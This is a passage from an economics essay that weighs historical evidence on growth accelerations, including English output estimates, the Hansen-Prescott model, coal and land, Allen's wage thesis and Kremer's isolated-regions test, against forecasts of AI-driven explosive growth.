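Garfinkel answered that a change from one kind of economy to another could easily take a few centuries and need not follow a neat formula. Population also surged after 1500 partly because maize and potatoes arrived from the Americas, which could happen only once. Garfinkel thought farming societies differed from industrial ones in many ways, including their sources of energy, their institutions and their use of science. Christiano replied that having so many differences makes a sudden jump less likely, because many separate causes would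 normally change at different times and produce a smooth curve. Garfinkel answered that the changes may have triggered one another.

The number of parameters in Hanson's model is a good reason to doubt his precise doubling times. It is a weaker reason to doubt the looser claim that something important changed around the Industrial Revolution, which Roodman's own test supports. In the same discussion, Roodman said that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, but complained that nobody had a simple theory of why episodes happen. A sum of exponentials, taken literally, also implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice.

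Hanson suggests that jumps may occur because a faster kind of growth is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or because a larger economy has more chances to discover one. In either case, jumps would also depend on size, and the two accounts would differ mainly in how suddenly growth responded. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, argued that any one invention raises output by a limited amount, so tractors stop adding to growth once every farm has one. Growth looks smooth only when such gains come close together.

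### Which past to extrapolate

If world growth accelerated steadily until the middle of the twentieth century, we need to explain why the acceleration then stopped. The essay *1960* (Slate Star Codex) plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates, and finds a nearly straight line heading for zero in the early twenty-first century. The economy left that line in 1960, which gives the essay its title. If the acceleration stopped because extra output no longer produced extra people, AI could restart it.

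Even if growth began to accelerate again from today's 3 percent a year, with Roodman's exponent, it would take about 55 years to reach 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth. The economy would have doubled six times by then. For an explosion to come sooner, AI would have to do more than restore the earlier pattern of acceleration.

If growth came in jumps, the slowdown needs less explanation, since roughly constant growth is normal within an era. Garfinkel puts the chance of at least one more jump above even, given the two already in human history. But the historical record is almost no help in predicting when another would happen, and the argument that AI would cause it has to rest on what AI can do.

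A new kind of growth might give some warning, because it would start in a small part of the economy. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. In Christiano's AI example, an automated sector that doubled every year or two would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy. But fast-growing sectors are common, and Hanson notes that almost all of them slow down once they are limited by the size of the rest of the economy.

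Halperin's choice between anchoring on the last 150 years and anchoring on the much longer acceleration depends partly on whether we measure the past in years or in doublings of world output. The period from 1820 to 2019 makes up less than 2 percent of the time since 10,000 BC, but it contains more than 40 percent of the doublings in Roodman's figures.

In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate should rise each time the economy doubles. The world economy has doubled more than once since 1960, but its growth has not sped up. The slow growth since then is therefore stronger evidence against continued acceleration than its short duration suggests.

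Davidson describes a third option, which is to distrust both models of acceleration and models of constant growth. Growth has risen enormously in the past, and people who don't know why should give some probability to it happening again. This argument doesn't rely on doubtful ancient data, but it doesn't determine how large that probability should be.

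## How fast did English growth rise, and is it a precedent for a tenfold increase?

Estimates of world output before 1700 are mostly guesswork, but English landlords, tax collectors and courts left enough records for economists to estimate English output year by year from the thirteenth century. England is therefore the best place to measure how much growth rose during the industrial transition and how long the rise took. People who expect AI to multiply growth by ten often cite England, because by some measures its growth rose more than tenfold.

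### Rebuilding output from farm accounts

Nobody measured national output in 1300, so Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, estimate it from physical quantities. For grain, they multiply the area sown by the yield per acre and subtract what farmers kept for seed and fodder. Until about 1500, the yields come from manorial accounts, the records lords kept of their own farms. Later yields come from probate inventories, which list what farmers owned when they died, and, from the eighteenth century on, from farmers' account books. The researchers then value the bushels, fleeces and gallons of milk at fixed prices and add them up, so that inflation does not count as growth.

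For industry before 1700, they use the output of tin, iron and coal, the wool left in England after exports, the supply of hides, and the number of new book titles. Services are harder to measure, so they use proxies including government revenue, shipping tonnage and the founding of new markets. They weight each sector by its size and divide the total by population.

The method assumes that housing and domestic service, about a sixth of the economy in 1700, grew exactly as fast as population, so they cannot add to estimated growth per person. The manorial accounts end in 1492 and the inventories begin in 1553, so the method infers the harvests in between from prices and wages. Around 1300, the crops and animal products in the estimates supply fewer than 1,500 calories per person per day, which is very little for people doing farm work, even if they also ate fish and garden vegetables. The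 estimates may therefore understate medieval harvests and overstate later growth.

They also conflict with the wage records. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, the 2015 book by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, finds that output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700, while daily wages suggest stagnation. One explanation they offer is that people worked more days. Someone who goes from 200 days a year to 250 earns a quarter more at the same daily wage. Broadberry and colleagues also doubt that the steep rise and fall of wages in the late Middle Ages was typical of the whole population. If longer working years explain much of the growth, it came from people giving up leisure, which they could not have kept doing indefinitely.

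### How Crafts and Harley lowered the estimates

Economists once believed that growth rose much more sharply during the Industrial Revolution. Many relied on an index of industrial output that Walther Hoffmann published in 1955. He had figures for only 56 percent of industry, and he scaled up the industries he had figures for to fill the gap. This roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which grew far faster than the rest. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley each noticed the problem in the 1980s.

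The error has a large effect. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew 23-fold and iron output 4.5-fold, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 percent. Suppose all the others doubled. If cotton and iron each make up 6 percent of industry at the start, total industrial output grows 3.4-fold, or 2.8 percent a year. If each makes up 12 percent, total output grows 4.8-fold, or 3.6 percent a year.

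Cotton's growth works out at about 7 percent a year. But cotton was only 6 percent of industry, and industry was about a third of the economy, so cotton at first added only about 0.15 percentage points to national growth.

Crafts and Harley's revised output figures also lowered estimates of productivity growth. Charles Feinstein had calculated that total factor productivity grew 1.3 percent a year from 1801 to 1830, and the revised figures reduced this to 0.35 percent. Crafts later revisited the question, after historians found that more people had worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. This meant that fewer workers had joined industry since then, so industrial output per worker must have grown faster than he had thought, though still more slowly than the older accounts implied. He concluded that the Crafts-Harley view "remains basically intact."

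Broadberry and colleagues' series, which uses many of the same sources as Crafts and Harley's, agrees closely with it. Crafts and Harley put total growth at 1.38 percent a year for 1780–1801 and 1.90 percent for 1801–30, compared with 1.54 and 1.69 percent in the newer series.

### Growth by period

The table gives the rates from the 2010 estimates, for England before 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards.

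| Period | Total output, % a year | Population, % a year | Output per person, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s to 1690s, average | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1340s to 1400s | −0.60 | −1.33 | 0.73 |
| 1450s to 1480s | −0.15 | 0.29 | −0.44 |
| 1600s to 1650s | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1650s to 1690s | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| 1700–1760 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
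| 1801–1830 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

The fastest growth per person before 1700 came after the Black Death, when total output fell but population fell faster. Between 1801 and 1830 the opposite happened. Total output grew quickly by the standards of the time, and population growth absorbed most of it. The change after 1800 was therefore larger than output per person alone suggests, because in earlier centuries population growth of 1.4 percent a year would have driven incomes down. (Bouscasse and colleagues, who estimate productivity directly, find that it began to grow around 1600.)

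Even in Britain's strongest years, total output grew only 2.3 percent a year, according to *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart 2026). The United States averaged 2.2 percent from 2000 to 2025.

In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark describes the same transition as abrupt. He measures efficiency instead of output, and finds that efficiency growth rose from near zero to almost 1 percent a year within about 50 years of 1800. The table gives this some support, since growth per person rose almost fivefold from 1801–30 to 1830–70. But total output accelerated much more gradually, over a century or more.

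### Clancy's case against the precedent

Many people find it unbelievable that world output could grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, which Davidson describes as roughly ten times today's rate. A common reply is that people in the 1700s would have found modern growth unbelievable too, and would have been wrong.

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks this reply claims too much. He accepts the figures behind it. Output per person in Britain grew about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. But he argues that single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began, whereas years with ten times the world's long-run average are much rarer now.

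A tenfold increase from 0.07 percent growth is only 0.7 percent, which a good harvest could easily exceed, while a tenfold increase from today's 2 percent is 20 percent. Someone in 1700 who heard a forecast of 1 percent growth had already lived through many years with growth that high, but hardly anyone in a rich country today has lived through a year of 20 percent growth.

Clancy then measures the acceleration against the standard deviation of yearly growth, which is roughly how far a typical year falls from the average. He works out how many standard deviations the English trend rose by, and asks what the same number would add to growth now:

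new trend = today's trend + 0.95 × (standard deviation today / standard deviation then)

Trend growth in England rose by 0.95 percentage points, from 0.07 to 1.02 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of growth before the rise was 3.8 points. The trend would have risen by a quarter of a standard deviation. If growth today averages 2 percent with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, a rise of the same relative size would add 0.8 points and bring the trend to 2.8 percent.

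Clancy's own estimate for the most advanced economies is also about 2.8 percent, far below 20 percent. That would still matter a great deal, because after 50 years people would be almost 50 percent richer than they would have been with 2 percent growth.

The formula gives a similar answer for almost any plausible inputs. If growth varies as much now as it did in pre-industrial England, the new trend is 2.95 percent, and if it varies half as much, about 2.5 percent. A 20 percent trend would require growth to vary about 19 times as much. In practice, Clancy's method applies the English rise in percentage points to today's growth, with a modest adjustment, whereas the usual argument applies the ratio.

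### Is yearly variation the right yardstick?

A good year differs from a higher trend because the gains from a trend accumulate. If a bad harvest cuts output by 4 percent and the next harvest restores it, output changes a lot in both years but ends up where it began. Over 400 years, trend growth of 0.07 percent a year raises income by about a third, while 1.02 percent a year raises it 58-fold.

Much of the early variation in growth was temporary. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, find that farming largely drove economic fluctuations until about 1730. People in 1700 had seen many single years of 1 percent growth, but a lasting rise to 1 percent would still have been new.

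On the same illustrative numbers, average growth over Clancy's 63-year fast period would have a standard deviation of only 3.8 / √63, or about 0.48 points, if each year's growth were independent of the last. The English acceleration would then be two standard deviations instead of a quarter of one. If every shock were fully reversed the following year, like a bad harvest followed by a normal one, the standard deviation would be 3.8 / 63, or 0.06 points, and the acceleration would be about 16 standard deviations. The true figure is somewhere between these two, because plague changed incomes for generations.

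A more direct check is to compare long periods. Broadberry and colleagues divide the years from the 1270s to the 1690s into nine periods. Their per-person growth rates average 0.17 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 0.34 percentage points. Growth of 1.22 percent a year in 1830–70 is about three standard deviations above that average. Nine periods of unequal length are a small sample, but the English acceleration no longer looks like ordinary variation.

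This weakens Clancy's first claim more than his estimate of 2.8 percent. American growth per person has stayed so close to 2 percent for 150 years that its long-run averages hardly vary, and three standard deviations of those averages would still be small.

The more serious problem is that neither kind of standard deviation measures how far a new technology could move the trend. Broadberry and colleagues find that recessions tended to shrink after about 1670, as the economy grew and diversified. Under Clancy's method, if an economy's yearly fluctuations halve, so does the acceleration that would count as equal to England's. But there is no reason to think that protecting harvests better, which reduces fluctuations, would make steam engines less useful.

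Random errors in the yearly estimates also make the past look more variable than it was, so the English acceleration looks smaller when measured in standard deviations. Interpolation removes real variation, which makes the acceleration look larger. In Broadberry and colleagues' series, government output before 1700 is a ten-year moving average, and population before 1541 comes from scattered parish records.

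### What the ratio measures

A small change in the estimate of the earlier growth rate, or in the dates chosen, changes the ratio of growth rates enormously because the earlier rate was close to zero.

| Comparison | Before | After | Ratio | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, 1270–1700 and 1700–1870 (Broadberry and colleagues) | 0.20% | 0.48% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Output per person, 1270–1700 and 1830–70 (Broadberry and colleagues) | 0.20% | 1.22% | 6 | 1.0 |
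| Total output, 1270–1700 and 1830–70 (Broadberry and colleagues) | 0.24% | 2.40% | 10 | 2.2 |
| Output per person, 1252–1652 and 1850–1913 (Clancy) | 0.07% | 1.02% | 15 | 0.95 |
| Output per person, before 1750 and in the modern United States (Halperin) | 0.01% | 2% | 200 | 2.0 |
| World total output, today and at the threshold for explosive growth | 3% | 30% | 10 | 27 |

The first five rows describe the escape from stagnation, and their ratios range from 2.4 to 200. The end date chosen for the slow period can by itself change the ratio a great deal. Clancy's slow period ends in 1652, just before half a century of fairly fast growth. In Broadberry and colleagues' figures, output per person (in 1990 dollars) was $638 in 1270, $978 in 1650 and $1,568 in 1700. Growth from 1270 therefore averages 0.11 percent a year if the period ends in 1650 and 0.21 percent if it ends in 1700.

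The rise in percentage points varies much less, from 0.3 to 2.2. A tenfold increase in today's growth rate would mean a rise at least 12 times the largest of these.

That doesn't make percentage points the correct measure. In Kremer's model, ten times as many inventors produce ten times the growth, whatever the starting rate, so anyone who accepts the model has a reason to think in ratios. But the forecast then depends on the model and on whether AI systems can substitute for inventors. The English record adds only that growth once rose far above its long-run average and stayed there. This is evidence against the view that a long period of steady growth rules out any large change, but it gives no particular support to a tenfold increase.

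### Two centuries or one decade

In Clancy's figures, the English acceleration began after 1652 and was complete by 1850, so it took about two centuries. In some forecasts for AI, growth accelerates within about ten years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

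Even in ratios, the most favourable measure for such forecasts, the difference in speed is large. English growth rose 15-fold over two centuries, so its rate doubled about every 50 years, whereas a tenfold rise in ten years would require a doubling every three years.

In models with a feedback loop, however, the number of doublings matters more than the number of years. England's total output grew about eightfold, or three doublings, between 1650 and 1850, and its growth rate rose about fivefold, or 1.7-fold per doubling. If world growth climbed evenly from 3 to 30 percent over ten years, the world economy would double just over twice, and its growth rate would rise almost threefold per doubling. That is still steeper than England's acceleration, but the difference is much smaller than when measured per year. The comparison supports forecasts of a tenfold increase only if feedback from output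 caused the English acceleration. If the acceleration took two centuries because people needed that long to learn new trades, move to towns and replace old equipment, faster economic growth would not shorten the process by nearly as much.

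## How did production stop depending on land?

In Kremer's and Jones's models, output depends on land as much in 1850 as in 1250, and incomes rise only because invention eventually outpaces population growth. Another explanation is that people became able to produce most things with hardly any land, so a growing population no longer made everyone poorer and ordinary technical progress began to raise incomes.

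### Two ways of making the same goods

The standard model of this change comes from Hansen and Prescott (2002), in *Malthus to Solow*. Their economy has two technologies, which can be thought of as farms and factories, and both make the same product:

farm output = F × capital^0.1 × labour^0.6 × land^0.3

factory output = S × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

F and S are the levels of the two technologies. The exponents, and the growth rates below, come from Hansen and Prescott (1998), a preliminary version of the paper.

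People can use either technology at any time. At first they all farm, because S is so low that a factory could not cover its costs. Building one pays only when

S > (r / 0.4)^0.4 × (w / 0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. The right-hand side is what the inputs for one unit of factory output would cost if S were 1.

In a Malthusian economy, that cost stays the same in the long run, because wages return to their old level and capital grows with the population, which keeps r constant. If S keeps growing, however slowly, it must eventually reach the threshold. Hansen and Prescott conclude that an industrial revolution is inevitable unless institutions prevent people from adopting the new technology.

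Income per person then starts to grow, even though neither technology improves faster than before. On farms, technology improves by about 0.09 percent a year, which supports population growth of 0.3 percent and leaves incomes unchanged. In factories, extra workers need only extra machines, which the economy can build, so population growth doesn't cancel the gains from better technology.

| | Growth of technology per year | Growth of income per person per year |
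|---|---|---|
| Farms only | 0.09% | 0 |
| Factories only, improving as slowly as farms | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| Factories only, at the rate Hansen and Prescott assume | 1.2% | 2% |

(Income grows faster than technology in the last two rows because higher output also pays for more capital per worker.)

The middle row is calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper, and it separates two effects. Escaping from land raises income growth only from zero to 0.15 percent. The rest of the rise to 2 percent comes from assuming that factory technology has always improved 13 times as fast as farm technology, even in the centuries before anyone ran a factory. The model takes this progress as given, with no explanation of who was making it.

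The model doesn't predict the date of the transition either. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, apply it to English records from 1245 to 1845. Factory productivity, S, can't be measured before factories exist, so they chose a value that makes factories profitable for the first time in 1745. They also assumed that progress then speeds up, with S growing by 10 percent every 25 years until 1870 and by 27 percent from 1895.

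The exercise is more useful for testing whether better farming would have delayed industry. Hansen and colleagues use Clark's productivity series, in which farming became much less productive after the fifteenth century. When they replace this fall with steady growth, factories still become profitable in 1745, because population growth again brings wages back to normal. This is reassuring because Bouscasse and colleagues found that an error in the series Clark published in 2010 created a false drop of about 22 percent in the 1540s.

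### Measuring productivity from wages

No one recorded the productivity of the English economy in 1400. Bouscasse and colleagues infer it from wages and population, using the relationship

wage = constant × A / L^0.7

where A is productivity and L is the number of workers. If a plague halves the population and productivity stays the same, wages should rise by 62 percent. If the population doubles and wages do not fall, productivity must have risen by 62 percent. The method therefore counts a change in wages as productivity growth only if a change in population can't account for it.

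The exponent of 0.7 is their Black Death estimate, which compares the 1340s with the 1360s. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. Estimating the exponent from the whole period gives very similar results.

The wage data are for unskilled building workers. Population figures come from manor and village records before 1540, and from the standard reconstruction by Wrigley and other historians for later years. Interest rates on land and on loans secured by property help to estimate how much capital there was. From 1760 the data also include land rents and a direct estimate of the capital stock. The table gives productivity growth per decade in three versions of the model.

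| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, importance of land fixed | 0 | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, importance of land falling after 1760 | 0 | 2% | 5% |

In all three versions, productivity was not growing before 1600, with a margin of error of about one percentage point per decade either way. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply growth of 0.4 percent per decade, which is within that margin, so the English evidence doesn't rule out the very slow progress that his loop predicts. The most likely starting decade is 1600, which is too early for the political reforms of 1688 to have caused the growth, but the simplest version leaves about a one in four chance that growth began after 1680.

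They prefer the last row. They use rents to estimate how much land mattered after 1760. In their model, landowners receive a share of output equal to land's exponent. The amount of land is fixed, so if that exponent had stayed the same, rent per acre would have risen as fast as total output. But rents rose modestly while population and capital grew enormously. They infer that land's exponent fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860.

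If land had mattered as much in 1850 as in 1750, rapid population growth should have pushed wages down hard, and only a huge rise in productivity could explain why they rose. If land mattered less, a smaller rise is enough. The estimated increase in productivity growth after 1810 is 13 percentage points per decade when the importance of land is held fixed, but only 3 points when it is allowed to fall. The declining role of land therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent acceleration in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues say that it also explains much of the rise in output growth, but they don't give a single figure for how much.

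The three-quarters figure depends on how important land was to begin with, and 0.54 is a high estimate of land's exponent. Kremer thought one-third was generous. An exponent of 0.54 for land also leaves labour with only 0.23, compared with 0.6 in Hansen and Prescott's model. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that landowners' true share would be lower if farmers could not easily substitute labour for land. If land mattered less in 1750, population growth would have pushed wages down less, leaving less apparent acceleration for the change in land's role to explain.

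The dates and rough growth rates are more robust. Using the wages of farm labourers or craftsmen makes little difference, and allowing for longer working years raises productivity growth to 3 percent per decade after 1600 and 6 percent after 1810. But Clark's series, based on rents, wages and returns to capital, shows no higher productivity in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850.

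### Coal in place of acres

Before people used much coal, energy came mostly from land. Forests supplied firewood, and fields supplied fodder for draught animals and food for workers, so getting more heat or motion required more land. This dependence on land is central to the historian E. A. Wrigley's account of English industrialisation. Bouscasse and colleagues reprint his estimates of energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules (million billion joules).

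| Source of energy | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draught animals | 21.1 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 50.1 |
| People | 14.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 67.8 |
| Firewood | 21.5 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
| Wind and water | 0.8 | 2.4 | 13.8 | 26.1 |
| Coal | 6.9 | 84.0 | 408.7 | 1,689.1 |
| Coal as a share of the total | 11% | 50% | 79% | 92% |

Replacing the coal that England and Wales used in 1850 would have taken 75 times as much firewood as they burned in 1700. This comparison is of energy consumed rather than useful work, and early steam engines wasted nearly all the heat from their coal. Even so, no plausible amount of forest could have supplied that much wood.

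Coal already provided half of all energy in 1700, when there were hardly any steam engines. It mainly replaced firewood as a source of heat then, while animals and people still did most of the pulling and lifting. Steam engines allowed coal to do that work too. Between 1800 and 1850, coal use grew fourfold, while the energy from draught animals grew by less than half.

This early use of coal may account for some of the estimated productivity growth of 2 percent per decade after 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues keep land's exponent constant until the 1760s because their data on rents and capital start then. If coal was already reducing the need for woodland in the seventeenth century, they counted that reduction as productivity growth.

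The economy kept using land. Energy from animals, people and firewood rose by 45 percent between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all of it came from fields and forests. Total energy use rose almost elevenfold over the same period, so most of the growth in energy use no longer required more land. Nobody can make more coal, so it is not an accumulable input, but miners could extract more each year without waiting for anything to grow.

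### Did expensive labour make machines worth inventing?

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to develop steam engines, coke-fired furnaces and spinning machines there first. Suppose a machine costs 600 pence a year in fuel, interest and repairs, and saves 100 days of work. It makes a profit where a day's work costs 8 pence and a loss where it costs 5. Cheaper fuel lowers the machine's annual cost, which makes it profitable at lower wages too.

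High wages discourage the move to factories in Hansen and Prescott's model, whereas in Allen's account they encourage it. The model's factories need as much labour relative to output as its farms do, so higher wages raise the threshold that S has to reach. In Allen's account, machines replace workers, so the incentive to adopt them depends on the cost of labour compared with fuel and capital.

*The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2013) compares wages across countries by dividing a labourer's annual earnings by the cost of keeping a family of four at bare subsistence, mostly on the cheapest local grain. Between 1700 and 1760, building labourers in northern Italy earned just enough to cover this cost. Those in London earned three times the cost, those elsewhere in southern England twice, and those in northern England one and a half times. Allen also estimates that English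 women who spun yarn in the 1780s earned a third more than French spinners, after adjusting for prices.

The regional figures fit Allen's argument poorly, because the cotton industry grew up mainly in the north, where English wages were lowest. The economic history blog post *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016) adds that Scotland industrialised at almost the same time as England despite its different wages. It also describes archival work by Judy Stephenson, who found that the London builders' "wages" behind much of Allen's case were fees paid for supplying labour, not what the workers received. Bouscasse and colleagues also use builders' pay, but this is a smaller problem for them, because if workers always received the same fraction of the fee, the data would misstate the level of wages but not their proportional changes.

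The longest dispute is about spinning. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) collected more than 2,500 records of hand spinners' earnings from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. Most of these spinners produced less than half the pound of fibre a day that contemporary writers claimed a strong woman could spin. They barely earned enough to live on, and their wages did not rise sharply before the new machines appeared.

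Humphries and Schneider also checked the sources behind Allen's figures, which he took mainly from the historian Craig Muldrew. Several of these sources were pamphlets by people promoting one branch of the cloth trade over another. Muldrew gives a rate of 3 pence a pound for spinning in 1588, but the rate for broadcloth in the original document is 20 pence a stone, or 1.4 pence a pound.

Allen, in *Spinning their Wheels*, replies that nobody knows how many hours these women worked. A woman who spun for part of the day might have earned little in total but a good deal per hour, and he considers the hourly wage the relevant one. In a rejoinder, Humphries and Schneider point out that nobody knows how many spinners matched the hardworking woman in his calculations. They add that he dropped the highest figure in his series, 12 pence a day for the early 1760s.

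Machines could still have been profitable even if spinners' daily earnings were low, because manufacturers paid by the pound. If a spinner produced half as much as Allen assumed and earned half as much, the yarn cost the manufacturer the same. The lack of a rise in women's wages is more damaging to Allen's argument, because he uses rising wages to explain why the machines came in the eighteenth century and not earlier. Humphries has suggested another motive for mechanisation, which is that factories let employers use cheap female and child labour under close supervision. On this view, low wages would be part of the reason for mechanisation.

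This dispute is about machines that saved labour, so the argument that coal reduced the need for land doesn't depend on what spinners earned.

### Why wages stagnated during early industrialisation

British workers may have been well paid by international standards, but English real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was growing. In some wage series, the stagnation lasts a few decades longer. Economists call this Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1845 that the owners of capital were taking the gains. People who worry that automation will repeat this pattern today often cite it.

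Bouscasse and colleagues offer a Malthusian explanation. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and as long as production still depended heavily on land, each extra worker lowered the wages of the rest. Between 1760 and 1780, for example, the British population grew by about 6 percent per decade, which, with the exponent of 0.7, lowers wages by about 4 percent. Productivity growth of 2 percent per decade, with the extra capital it encourages, raises them by about 2.6 percent. Wages should therefore have fallen by a little under 2 percent per decade, even if capitalists took no larger share than before.

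This doesn't prove Engels wrong, because the model assumes that competition between employers kept wages in line with what workers produced. In an earlier model of Allen's, population growth is also necessary for the pause, but slow investment and the difficulty of replacing workers with machines contribute to it too.

Population more than tripled while wages stagnated, which may seem odd if population responded so weakly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that people worked more days each year, so their annual incomes rose even when their daily wages did not. Once they allow for this, their model accounts for most of the increase.

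The pause ended as land became less important. How far steady productivity growth can hold wages above the Malthusian level depends on

productivity growth / (land's exponent × response of population growth to income)

The logarithm of the long-run wage rises in proportion to this ratio, so halving land's exponent squares the factor by which wages eventually rise. In the version with changing working days, land's exponent falls from 0.49 to 0.22. With productivity growth of 6 percent per decade, that fall changes the eventual wage increase from fourfold to 18-fold. On these estimates, workers would have become far richer even without the demographic transition, though only over centuries.

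### What this means for models based on faster invention

A model that keeps land's importance fixed attributes the whole takeoff to faster invention, so it overstates how much invention sped up. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth after 1810 was more than five times its earlier rate if land's importance stayed the same, but only two and a half times if it fell. Estimates of the feedback between people and ideas that are based on the English takeoff will therefore be much higher if they assume land's importance stayed the same.

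The decline in land's role could also have started the feedback loop. In Jones's model, growth accelerates when the contribution of ideas exceeds the loss from land. With the modern American estimate of 0.32 for ideas, the difference is −0.22 when land's exponent is 0.54 and +0.03 when it is 0.29. A fall in land's exponent could therefore turn slowing growth into accelerating growth, even if inventors became no more productive. These numbers come from different countries and centuries, so they show only that the effect could be large enough to matter.

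The shift still required inventions such as the steam engine. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether the steam engine's effects count as productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. The two explanations are also compatible. Kremer's loop could explain the centuries of progress in factory technology that Hansen and Prescott leave unexplained, and incomes would then have taken off when that technology crossed the threshold. Growth could look like a sudden jump even if knowledge had been accumulating smoothly.

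A feedback loop can keep accelerating growth for as long as its conditions hold, but the acceleration from needing less land must end because land's exponent cannot fall below zero. In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth settles at a constant 2 percent a year once nearly all production has moved to factories. So the part of the English acceleration that came from needing less land is no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. Growth could jump again if production escaped another scarce input, and some economists expect AI to make this possible with labour.

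## Did larger populations cause faster invention?

In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people. Fitting a curve to world population can't test these two links separately, because population is both cause and effect. A better test compares places whose populations differed for reasons unrelated to invention, such as how much land they had at the end of the ice age.

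### Five regions cut off by the sea

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If every region began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and so more potential inventors. They should therefore have had more advanced technology by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

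| Region | Land, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density Kremer's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | none given |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who had fewer tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders included.

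Those odds make a random order unlikely, but a large landmass has advantages besides more inventors, probably including more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate. The geographer Jared Diamond argues that the size and orientation of the continents, and the species native to them, largely determined when farming began. The Old World could have led for that reason even if the number of inventors made no difference. With only five regions, nobody can compare two that had the same crops but different amounts of land.

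The predicted densities are a harder test than the ranking. Kremer chose the research productivity that matches the Old World's actual density, then used it to predict the other regions' densities. The model correctly implies that density in Australia and Tasmania would barely change in 11,500 years, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual one. He gets a closer figure, about 0.2, by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The fit is also precarious, because with the productivity he chose, his formula gives the Old World an infinite population about 70 years after 1500.

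### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

Most of the argument has been about Tasmania, because its history looks like the loop between population and technology running backwards. Kremer, citing Diamond's article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Discover, 1993), lists things that Tasmanians lacked, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, stone tools with handles and the ability to make fire. They had once made bone tools but later stopped.

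The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation. In Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, first published in 2004, young people copy the most skilled person they can find, but usually do it worse. Occasionally a pupil surpasses the teacher, which is likelier when there are more pupils. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is the average loss in copying and β is how much the copies vary. Suppose that α is seven times β. A population then needs about 615 people to keep the skill from declining. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, it needs about 1,670.

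Population has a much weaker effect here than in Kremer's loop. Because N enters as a logarithm, doubling the population from 100 million to 200 million speeds up learning by no more than doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000. In Kremer's loop, every doubling of the population doubles the growth rate of technology.

The evidence that Tasmanians lost skills is thin. According to *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one involved breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which is easier than making the woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians produced later. In *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, Taylor re-examined the historical accounts behind the claim about fire and found them few and ambiguous. Archaeological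 evidence does support the claim that Tasmanians stopped eating scale fish, but they may have chosen to stop.

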